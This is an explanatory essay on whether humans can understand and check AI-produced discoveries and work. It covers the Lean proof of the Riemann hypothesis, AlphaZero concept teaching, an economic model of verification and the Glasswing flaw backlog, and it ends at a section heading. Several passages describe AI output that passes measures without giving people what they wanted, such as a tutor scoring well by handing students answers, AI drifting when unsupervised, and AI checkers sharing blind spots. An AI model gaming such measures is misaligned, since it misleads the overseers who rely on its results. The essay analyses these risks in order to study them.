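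The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November as millions of lines of Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative declared full confidence in the proof the next day. Alpöge published no paper for people to read. He said it would have been 60,000 pages long, which would take a mathematician more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day, though he bet that most of it was unnecessary.

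De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, refuse to call this a proof. For them a proof has to be something people can share and follow, and it has to give them insight. They point out that mathematicians' own proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and rely on what other mathematicians already understand. People can define "proof" that way if they like, but the definition doesn't change what they can now do with the result. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than

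√*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. At *x* = 10²⁰ that allows an error of about 18 billion, or less than one part in 100 million. Mathematicians had proved many results that depended on the hypothesis in this way, and they can now drop the "if" from all of them without reading any of the 60,000 pages.

People can accept that a result is true and still not understand why. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought most of the mathematicians who complained about the proof believed the theorem but wanted a proof they could understand.

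People have a better chance of understanding a proof of ordinary length. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, known as matrices, takes about *n*³ steps by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller blocks cuts the total to about *n*^2.81, and later researchers reduced the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in early October. On 24 November it argued in a 111-page paper that no method can do better. A computer has checked only part of that proof, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

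Outsiders have already learned a good deal from this work. Faisal (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Rafael Pass had published independent work on the faster method by late November, less than two months after OpenAI's paper. Someone who can prove a result in a different way usually understands it, though a new proof is weaker evidence of understanding now that mathematicians can ask an AI to help.

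The November paper also contained a discovery that OpenAI had missed. On the way to its main theorem, the model proved that the work needed to decide whether all *n* items in a list are different grows faster than *n*. Nobody had previously proved more than linear growth for problems of this kind, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). Two outside mathematicians found the result within eleven days by reading the proof.

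Specialists could apparently also recognise the ideas in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using a method from his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The accusation makes sense only if Buckmaster could tell what method the proof used, whether or not he is right about where it came from.

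Most of the October manuscripts have been harder to understand. In another post, theHigherGeometer quotes a blogger who found most or all of them difficult even for experts. The blogger expects people to read, repair and rewrite them, but thinks this will take time. A colleague of the blogger had asked Claude for a clearer version of one paper and got it, so bad writing probably caused some of the difficulty. For comparison, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 in about 70 pages. Other mathematicians needed roughly three years and several hundred pages to work out the details of that one proof.

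They made that effort partly because ideas from one proof often help with other problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do all sorts of new things with them, some of them practical. He took this as another reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to have AI understand and apply the ideas as well. That condition matters because an idea's usefulness alone doesn't show that the one who understands it has to be human.

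### Discoveries that nobody can take in

The computational biologist Matthew Carter expects the same trouble in the other sciences. In *The Legibility Problem*, he gives that name to the risk that AI will produce scientific knowledge that doesn't fit human understanding. AI systems might express their findings in concepts that match none of ours, or in a form that suits other AI systems better than people.

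He separates this from interpretability, the attempt to see what happens inside a neural network. Suppose an AI proposes a new electrode recipe for a sodium battery. Researchers might trace every calculation that led to the recipe and still find that it made no sense as chemistry. Or they might understand the recipe as soon as they read it, even if they couldn't see into the AI at all. Interpretability would help in the first case only if it produced an explanation that a chemist could use.

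Carter uses chess as a model for what might happen. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, and for some years such partnerships played the best chess. After DeepMind's AlphaZero arrived in 2017, a human partner added nothing. Players now trust chess programs' moves even when they can't explain them. Carter thinks science is entering a similar period of partnership and that scientists shouldn't expect it to last. He adds that, unlike a chess program, which cannot change the rules of the game, a scientific AI could replace the concepts people use to describe the world.

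Human scientists have replaced their concepts before, as when physicists gave up solid particles with definite positions for quantum mechanics. Carter, following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, notes that such changes took generations. AI systems might complete one in months, especially if they worked mainly with each other. His example of AI systems drifting away from people is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Users had registered more than 2.5 million agents there, and some of the agents stopped using English. Carter concedes that Moltbook had little to do with science.

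He also discusses metformin, the diabetes drug that people have taken for more than 70 years without a settled explanation of how it works. But people developed metformin through a long series of steps, from herbal medicine through purification and animal studies to clinical trials, and a drug designed by AI might not have that history.

Carter goes further and says that discoveries people cannot interpret "cannot be deployed". His own example, metformin, counts against this, because doctors prescribe it, like lithium, on the evidence of trials. A hospital can use a treatment without an explanation of how it works, as long as it has instructions it can follow and evidence that they work.

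He has better grounds for worrying that valuable findings will be stranded in AI output that no institution can read or act on. Suppose an AI suggests 40,000 electrolytes for sodium batteries, and a laboratory can test 200 a year. Testing them all would take 200 years. A chemist who understood why the most promising ones should work could sort them into a few families and test only one of each. An AI could do the sorting too, but then the laboratory would have to trust the AI's choice of experiments.

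People overlooked discoveries long before AI, and computers may help them find as many as they cause them to miss. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while another reported that blood flows too slowly in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes their fingers go white in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. An AI that had read all the medical literature could make such connections routinely, and most of them would be easy to understand.

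Physicists already face this problem on a small scale. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, builds programs that design quantum experiments. Krenn and Champion report that some of the designs were beyond any human physicist, that laboratories have carried out many of them, and that understanding how one works usually takes weeks. If a program produced one design every working day and each took a physicist three weeks to understand, fifteen physicists could just keep up. A hundred designs a day would require 1,500 physicists.

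Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist can understand, which he calls a "dystopia of future science". He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks that tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

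### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess provides the best experiment so far on whether people can learn ideas that only a machine had discovered. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's strongest players.

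AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search that tries out possible continuations. For each position, the network produces thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had also considered, and looked for a set of weights *v* for which

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the internal numbers after move *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ for those of the worse line. They also minimized the total size of the weights, which leaves most of them at zero. The resulting *v* picks out something that the preferred line has more of, such as space for the pieces, without anyone having to name it. They called each such *v* a concept.

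This produced many candidates, some familiar and some useless. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving a given concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between human grandmasters. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both stages.

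The four grandmasters all held or had held a world championship title. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

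| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack, then retreated to the grandmaster's square when Black chased it away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so the detour was not the wasted move it appears to be. Several moves later, the weakness let White give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser ones and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

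The gain is encouraging but rests on little data. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because if each concept counts once, eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average can't have a standard error below about 0.32. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation, but the later puzzles may have been easier, and the paper describes no comparison group that practised on hard puzzles without AlphaZero's help. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, though players of this standard do that anyway.

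It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the machine. The last puzzles were new, so the players must have done more than memorise, and recognising new cases counts for a lot on de Regt and Dieks's test. But Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the example positions for one concept have in common. The players may have learned to use an idea that neither they nor the researchers could put into words. According to Newsroom America's summary of Huckins's excerpt, scientists would be less content than chess players if they couldn't explain their methods to colleagues, and science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

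Schut and colleagues taught only ideas that a weaker machine had already learned from examples, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. The pupils were also about as well prepared as any human could be. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can mark every answer immediately, whereas a physicist may wait years to find out whether an idea was right. If only the best specialists can learn from the machine, people will understand its discoveries only as long as they keep producing such specialists, whose skill could fade if nobody needed it.

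### Whether correct predictions are enough

Some people think science can do without explanations. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that researchers with enough data could rely on correlations and stop building models of how the world works. AI has made that view more plausible. Krenn and Champion mention AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein shapes led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They also mention programs that use gravitational waves to locate two neutron stars about to merge, so astronomers can point their telescopes in time.

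They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every chemical reaction and every physics experiment. It would transform technology, they say, but scientists would still want to know how it reached its answers. That is surely true of scientists, but a sailor who wants to know whether a storm is coming, or a patient who wants to know which drug will help, would mostly be content with the prediction. Demanding an explanation first would delay their response to the storm or the illness. Human explanations have also often been wrong, including the theory that led doctors to bleed their patients for centuries.

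The history of scurvy shows that people can use a remedy without understanding why it works, but may then weaken it without realizing. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave sailors with scurvy various remedies, and those who ate oranges and lemons recovered. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in the 1790s and largely got rid of the disease, although nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less of the vitamin. The navy didn't know what made lemons work, and limes seemed just as good because they were just as sour. Steamships had made most voyages too short for anyone to notice the difference, but scurvy came back on polar expeditions, and some doctors blamed bad meat.

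Accurate predictions can also mislead people who act on them. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the records because hospitals treated these patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, some of them would have died. The researchers caught the problem because the program produced rules they could read. They decided against a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

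Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is usually a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity. The pneumonia case fits this argument well, because a readable rule revealed the problem but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could explain it. On Sullivan's view, scientists could learn a lot from a model they couldn't see into if they did enough other research to find out what its predictions depended on.

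Practising scientists are often less hopeful. *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, which examines whether networks that forecast the weather also help people understand it, quotes the researcher Isaac Tamblyn. He had seen AI produce results that were not obvious beforehand, but wasn't sure he had gained any general understanding from them. It also quotes Artem Kaznatcheev, who warned in 2013 that prediction attracts funding by producing quick results, to the detriment of the understanding science needs in the long run.

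The lime juice and asthma cases both show that somebody needs to know why, but that somebody could be an AI. An AI that understood vitamin C would have warned the navy about limes. So the more serious version of the opposing view is that science needs understanding, but the understanding doesn't have to be human. The AI's understanding would have been enough for the sailors, but the admirals would have had to follow or ignore advice they couldn't judge. They could still have asked for a trial of limes against lemons, which requires no chemistry. A government that insisted on such trials would keep some control over technology it did not understand, but only where people suspected there was something to test.

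### Explaining, translating and carrying on

Krenn's group has shown that a program can make its results easier to understand if its designers aim for that from the start. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents a quantum-optics experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and removes every part the experiment doesn't need. Krenn and Champion say that physicists can usually understand its solutions immediately. In one case Theseus found a way to create entanglement, a quantum link between particles, together with a signal that confirms success. The solution applied to particles with two possible states, but the physicists saw at once why it worked and extended it themselves to particles with more states. They had understood the solution in de Regt and Dieks's sense.

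The graphs work because they happen to suit quantum optics, and few fields have anything similar. Carter also suspects that real breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility, in which case a program that searched only for simple answers would miss them. One alternative is to find the answer first and simplify it later, as the blogger's colleague did by asking Claude to rewrite a paper. If Alpöge is right that most of his 60,000 pages are unnecessary, it may be possible to shorten the Riemann proof a good deal too. Nobody knows yet whether one person could understand all of what remained.

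Carter wants some AI systems to specialise in explaining discoveries, and others to act as a "translation layer" between human and machine science. Their explanations could be clear and satisfying but wrong. People overestimate how well they understand even a zip, so asking them whether an explanation helped is a poor test of whether they understood. It would be better to ask them to predict new cases, as in the final stage of the chess experiment. Krenn and Champion have developed a similar test of understanding based on teaching, but admit that it doesn't scale, because a person has to learn something each time.

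Translating an AI's ideas for people depends on how much the two have in common. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, although it had never seen people play. This suggests that some ideas are useful enough for people and machines to find independently. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less overlap in the deeper layers of another grandmaster-level program. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers account for its better play, so the part of the program people most want to learn from would be the hardest to translate.

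People can learn concepts they have no words for and invent the words afterwards. Erwin Schrödinger introduced the term "entanglement" in 1935 for something that baffled physicists, and students now design experiments around it. Schut and colleagues think a truly new chess concept might also need a new name. But physicists took decades to get comfortable with entanglement, so if an AI changed its concepts every few months, the people translating them would never catch up.

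Mathematicians face a version of this choice with Lean. Some AI enthusiasts want to convert all of mathematics into Lean as a legacy for future generations. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) like the idea in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* and think a coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians explore. But they are alarmed by calls to do it as fast as possible, which they think would probably cause lasting damage. The Riemann proof suggests what they might fear. People could look up what is true in a library of correct but mostly unreadable results, but they would learn little else from it.

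The philosopher Brandon Boesch, whom Carter cites, expects people to keep doing science alongside superhuman AI because they are naturally curious. Human scientists would lag behind and often rediscover what AI had already found, though the work would keep them in practice. Chess players could follow AlphaZero's ideas because people had kept playing seriously for twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But a battery company would not need to wait for human scientists or consult them, so their work would preserve people's ability to understand technology without giving them any say in it. People might not even use that ability. Grandmasters study how the machines play because it helps them beat other grandmasters, and human scientists would need a comparable reason to study an AI's results instead of pursuing their own.

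## Whether human checking can keep pace with machine output

People can often use something they don't understand, such as a drug with an unknown mechanism or a proof too long to read, if they can check that it works. Verification means finding out whether a piece of work does what people wanted, which may take more than running tests. For example, the home battery that didn't do what its owners wanted during power cuts had passed every test its makers set.

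AI already produces some kinds of work faster than people can check them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's limited capacity to check AI's work will become the main limit on the economy. They disagree with Restrepo, in whose model growth depends on computing power and people are dispensable. In their model, AI's work adds to output only if people can verify it, and its value depends on how much human judgement goes with it. If verified AI work and human judgement have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises the economy's effective labour only tenfold when the amount of human judgement stays the same.

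### What it costs to do a task and to check it

Catalini and colleagues give every task two costs. The first is the cost of having AI do it:

cost to automate = *H* / (*C* × *K*).

*H* is the task's entropy, roughly how many things someone must measure to do it well. Planning a company's strategy has higher entropy than sorting its invoices. *C* is computing power and *K* is knowledge, including published science and companies' private records. AI takes over a task when this cost falls below the human wage.

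The other cost is that of having a person check the result:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*.

Here *w* is the checker's wage and *t* is the feedback delay, the time it takes for the quality of the work to become clear. A programmer learns within a second that a line of code won't run, but an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. *S* is the checker's experience, which lets them foresee some of the outcome. People check a task only if the cost of checking it is below the verification budget, the most anyone will pay for the check.

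Suppose a battery company has four equally important tasks, a wage of 100 and a verification budget of 100. All the figures are invented. The table shows the cost to automate each task when computing power times knowledge is 10 and after it has grown to 2,000. It also shows the cost to verify each task when the checkers' experience is 10 and after it has fallen to 4.

| Task | Entropy | Delay | Automate (10) | Automate (2,000) | Verify (experience 10) | Verify (experience 4) |
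|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort test data | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 | 25 |
| Write charging software | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 125 |
| Design a cell | 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 500 |
| Choose the next chemistry | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

At first, AI is cheaper than a person only at sorting data. People can afford to check both the data and the charging software, so they can check everything AI does. Once computing power times knowledge reaches 2,000, AI does all four tasks for less than the wage. But the extra computing power hasn't made people any better at checking, so they can still afford to check only those two tasks.

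Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. In the example, the gap starts at −¼ (¼ − ½) and rises to ½ (1 − ½). If the engineers' experience then falls to 4, they can affordably check only the sorted data, and the gap grows to ¾ (1 − ¼).

The company can be at risk even when the gap is small. If AI did only the first two tasks and people could check only the last two, the gap would be zero, but nobody would be checking AI's work. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say the danger comes from tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check, which they call the "runaway risk zone".

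### Why companies would use unchecked work

The battery company could refuse to use cell designs that it can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use unchecked work anyway, because they would get all the savings and bear only part of the harm. Suppose it costs 200 to check a design, and an unchecked design causes an average of 1,000 in damage through fires and early failures. If customers and their neighbours bear nine tenths of the damage, the company loses only 100, so it saves 100 by not checking. Stricter liability rules would change that calculation by making the company pay for more of the damage.

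The harm depends on how much unchecked work there is and how often it goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues define the leak of unverified work as

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*,

where *L* is the amount of AI labour, *s* is the verifiable share, and *τ* is alignment, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the AI does what people want. If alignment is 0.9 and AI labour is 100, the company with experienced engineers has a leak of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5. When the engineers' experience falls to 4, the leak rises to 0.1 × 0.75 × 100, or 7.5, although the AI is no worse than before.

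Catalini and colleagues first define the verifiable share as the share of all tasks that people can verify. In the example's early stage, when AI only sorted data, that share would be a quarter, and the formula would give a large leak even though people could check everything AI did. They avoid this by calculating the leak from the share of AI's own tasks that people can verify, so it starts at zero.

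Leaked work uses real resources and looks like a success by every available measure, but isn't what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor that scores well for helpfulness because it gives students the answers. Another of their examples is an investment fund that earns steady profits by taking on a hidden risk of collapse, as the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did before 1998. If such work spread, official output could grow while people got less of what they wanted, which they call a "hollow economy".

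The paper subtracts the leak from the money available for new investment. If people consume 75 out of an output of 100 and replacing worn-out equipment costs 20, then 5 is left. A leak of 5 uses up all of it, and a leak of 7.5 makes the capital stock shrink. This assumes that one unit of misdirected AI labour destroys one unit of output, and the paper gives no evidence for that rate. A useless report might reduce output by almost nothing, whereas a hidden fault in a power grid could reduce it by far more than the value of the labour that went into it.

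A reader of Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter, objected that a hollow economy doesn't require AI, since companies already make a lot of plastic junk and social media posts that make nobody happier. That is a fair objection to the name, but the maker of a plastic toy usually knows what it is selling, while a company with a large leak would not know which of its products were faulty.

### How experience could run down

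The example simply assumed that the engineers became less experienced. Catalini and colleagues try to explain why this might happen with an equation for the yearly change in experience:

change in *S* = *δE*^*γ* (*M* + *σP*)^(1−*γ*) − *dS*.

*E* is the time people spend studying, *M* is the time they spend on measurable work (work whose results someone can score), and *P* is the time they spend practising in simulators. The other symbols are constants: *σ* is how realistic the simulators are, *γ* is how much study matters compared with practice, *δ* is how fast people learn, and *d* is the share of experience people lose each year.

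AI takes over measurable work first, and junior staff have traditionally learned their trade by doing that work. The equation for experience multiplies study by practice, so no amount of study makes up for having no practice. If the two matter equally, cutting practice to a quarter halves the experience people gain each year.

Catalini and colleagues also give a simpler version in which experience settles at (*M* + *P*)/*d*. If people spend half their time on measurable work and lose 5% of their experience a year, it settles at 0.5/0.05, or 10. If work and practice together drop to a fifth of their time, it settles at 4. The battery company's engineers can afford to check the charging software only while their experience stays above 5. But it would take about 36 years to fall that far, and the managers who automated the work would probably have retired by then.

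Better simulators could fill the gap, but Catalini and colleagues see a limit. A simulator that reproduced a task perfectly would also let AI learn the task. People would then be training for the part of the job that AI could do, and the simulator would lack the unusual cases that only people could judge.

Experts can also speed up their own replacement. When an engineer rejects an AI's cell design and writes down why, the company can use the note to train its next AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", and their model adds to the stock of knowledge each year in proportion to the time experts spend checking. Experts as a group might prefer to keep their knowledge to themselves, but if one refuses to share it, the company can pay another.

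But the same notes could make checking easier. A record of every cell that failed, with the reasons, would help a young engineer spot a bad design long before it reached a customer. Catalini and colleagues accept that good records can shorten the feedback delay. Whether the notes widen or narrow the gap therefore depends on whether they help the AI more than they help the people who check it, which the model doesn't determine.

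Finally, Catalini and colleagues expect AI to drift away from what people want when nobody corrects it. In the simplified model, alignment settles at

*V* / (*V* + *ηG*),

where *V* is the time people spend on checking and steering, *G* is the measurability gap and *η* is how quickly unsupervised AI drifts. Suppose *V* is 0.1 and *η* is about 0.022, which gives an alignment of 0.9 when the gap is ½. When the gap widens to ¾, alignment falls to about 0.86, and the battery company's leak rises from 5 to almost 11 instead of 7.5. The company would have less checked work and worse unchecked work at the same time.

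### How much of the result comes from the definitions

In Catalini and colleagues' model, computing power doesn't speed up human verification, partly because of how they define it. When people find a way to measure whether work is good, for example by writing a test that software must pass, they count running the test as execution, which AI can do. Human verification covers only what machines can't yet measure, so any checking that computing power sped up would no longer count as human.

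The problem is still real. No one had written a test for whether customers wanted the battery for power cuts, so a person had to notice. But the definition leaves open how much checking will remain for people, which could be a great deal or almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect the part that only people can do to keep shrinking.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the work, goes further, saying that the time a person needs to check AI's output is "fixed by biology". But in the model, that time depends on tools and experience. If a new test cut the delay in choosing a battery chemistry from 100 to 1, the cost to verify the choice would fall from 1,000 to 10. That would be low enough for the engineers to check it, even though it is the hardest of the four tasks.

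Computer-checked proofs have already made mathematics easier to check, and Catalini and colleagues give new proofs as an example of easy verification. Other fields, such as battery testing, may not get a similar tool. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes the same gap between easy and hard checking within AI research. Researchers can score an AI's coding or mathematics automatically, but honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard even to define. Lermen therefore expects automation to improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

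The formula also overstates the cost of long delays. It multiplies the wage by the whole delay, but an engineer running a fifteen-year battery test can start it and then do other work. Catalini and colleagues reply that checkers are responsible for a mistake until it comes to light, and want to be paid for carrying that risk. That may be true of an investor in a start-up, but an engineer testing batteries mostly needs space to keep them and time to wait.

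The result depends even more on the assumption about wages. The example kept the wage at 100 while experience fell. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues suppose that an expert's wage rises faster than their experience. If the wage is the square of experience, it is 100 for engineers with an experience of 10 and 16 for those with an experience of 4. Checking a cell design would then cost 100 × 20/10, or 200, with the more experienced engineers and 16 × 20/4, or 80, with the less experienced ones. Losing experience would increase the number of tasks people could afford to check from two to three. Experts might instead become more expensive as they became rarer, which would restore the original result. Determining which effect is stronger would require data on what checkers earn.

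### When one AI checks another

Companies could also have AI do the checking. In the model, the cost of this falls towards zero as computing power grows, so companies can soon afford to have AI check every task. Catalini and colleagues think this would give companies false confidence, because AI systems can miss the same errors. If the AI that designs cells wrongly predicts that a certain glue survives heat, the AI that checks the design may make the same mistake.

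Adding checkers helps much less when all the systems share the same false assumptions. If an AI makes a mistake in 10% of its designs and a checker misses 10% of those mistakes, then 1% of designs go out with a mistake. A second checker that also misses 10%, independently of the first, would reduce this to 0.1%. But if half the mistakes come from shared false assumptions and no checker catches them, one checker would let 5.5% of designs through with a mistake, and adding more checkers could not get the figure below 5%.

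There is good evidence that errors overlap. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 350 AI models (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

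These results support the concern, but not the size of the penalty that Catalini and colleagues apply to AI checking. When AI does the checking, they multiply the rate at which AI drifts by a number "much greater than 1", which they chose rather than estimated. Their equation also multiplies the rate of drift by the measurability gap. If the gap takes AI checks into account, cheap AI checking reduces it to zero, and the drift disappears however large the penalty is. The penalty has an effect only if the gap continues to count human checks alone.

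Human checkers can share blind spots too. They attend the same universities and read the same textbooks, and Knight and Leveson's human programmers made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately. An AI checker that shares some blind spots with the AI it checks might still find more mistakes than a tired engineer with different ones. Another reader of Import AI pointed out that it seems contradictory to suppose that AI does every task at least as well as the best human and then require people to verify its work. If AI is also better at checking, people add something only when they notice different mistakes or when someone has to decide what counts as a mistake.

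A person can be useful in both of these ways without being the better checker. Suppose AI checkers catch 95% of mistakes and a human catches 30%, but the human is just as likely to catch a mistake the AI missed as any other. Adding the human cuts the share of mistakes that get through from 5% to 3.5%. Whether that is worth the wage depends on how much harm the mistakes would do, which is probably little for an advertisement and a lot for a battery mounted in someone's hallway.

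### A backlog of software flaws

The search for security flaws in software is one case where AI's output outgrows human review. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its most capable models to find flaws in widely used programs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that outsiders can see results only for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco don't list the flaws they find and fix in their own products.

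An Anthropic dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible software flaws on 2 November. Six outside security firms review them by reproducing each problem, judging how serious it is and writing a report for the people who maintain the program. By then the firms had reviewed 6,376, or about 17%, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

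Earlier figures show when the reviewers fell behind. The first row of the table below comes from Anthropic's dashboard in May. For the second row, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of possible flaws on 8 September, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the number reviewed by 26 August.

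| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 21,119 |
| Late August to early September | 26,153 | 5,008 | 21,145 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 31,590 |

Over the summer the firms reviewed about as many flaws as Claude found, roughly 3,100, so the backlog hardly changed. In the autumn Claude found about 11,800 more, and the firms reviewed fewer than 1,400. At that pace, about 20 a day, they would need more than four years to clear the backlog even if Claude found no more.

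Anthropic responded by letting some reports skip the review. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Maintainers who sign up for the new service, which Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* calls an "optional fast track", get reports straight from the models. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check. It had reported some of those 3,225 before the new service began.

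This gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to check them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used by an enormous number of devices. He received 45 reports and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were minor ones, and VulnCheck says the other nine were still undecided.

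The 94% of findings that the security firms confirmed measures something different from Stenberg's results, which look much worse. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a confirmed finding may be one that somebody else has already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The firms also prioritise the flaws that look most serious, so their success rate may not apply to the rest of the list. Curl is a single program, which many people have already searched for flaws. Nobody has reviewed the other 31,590 findings, so their true rate is unknown.

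These figures also show a gap in Catalini and colleagues' model, whose formula for the verifiable share depends on the cost of checking one task of each kind but not on the number of tasks. If AI labour at the battery company rose from 100 to 1,000, people would still check half of it under the formula, which is ten times as much work as before. Catalini and colleagues do say elsewhere that checkers will have to ration their time and rely on samples. But Glasswing's reviewers have fallen behind because there are so many flaws, even though they can check any single one fairly quickly.

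### Why fixing a flaw differs from verifying it

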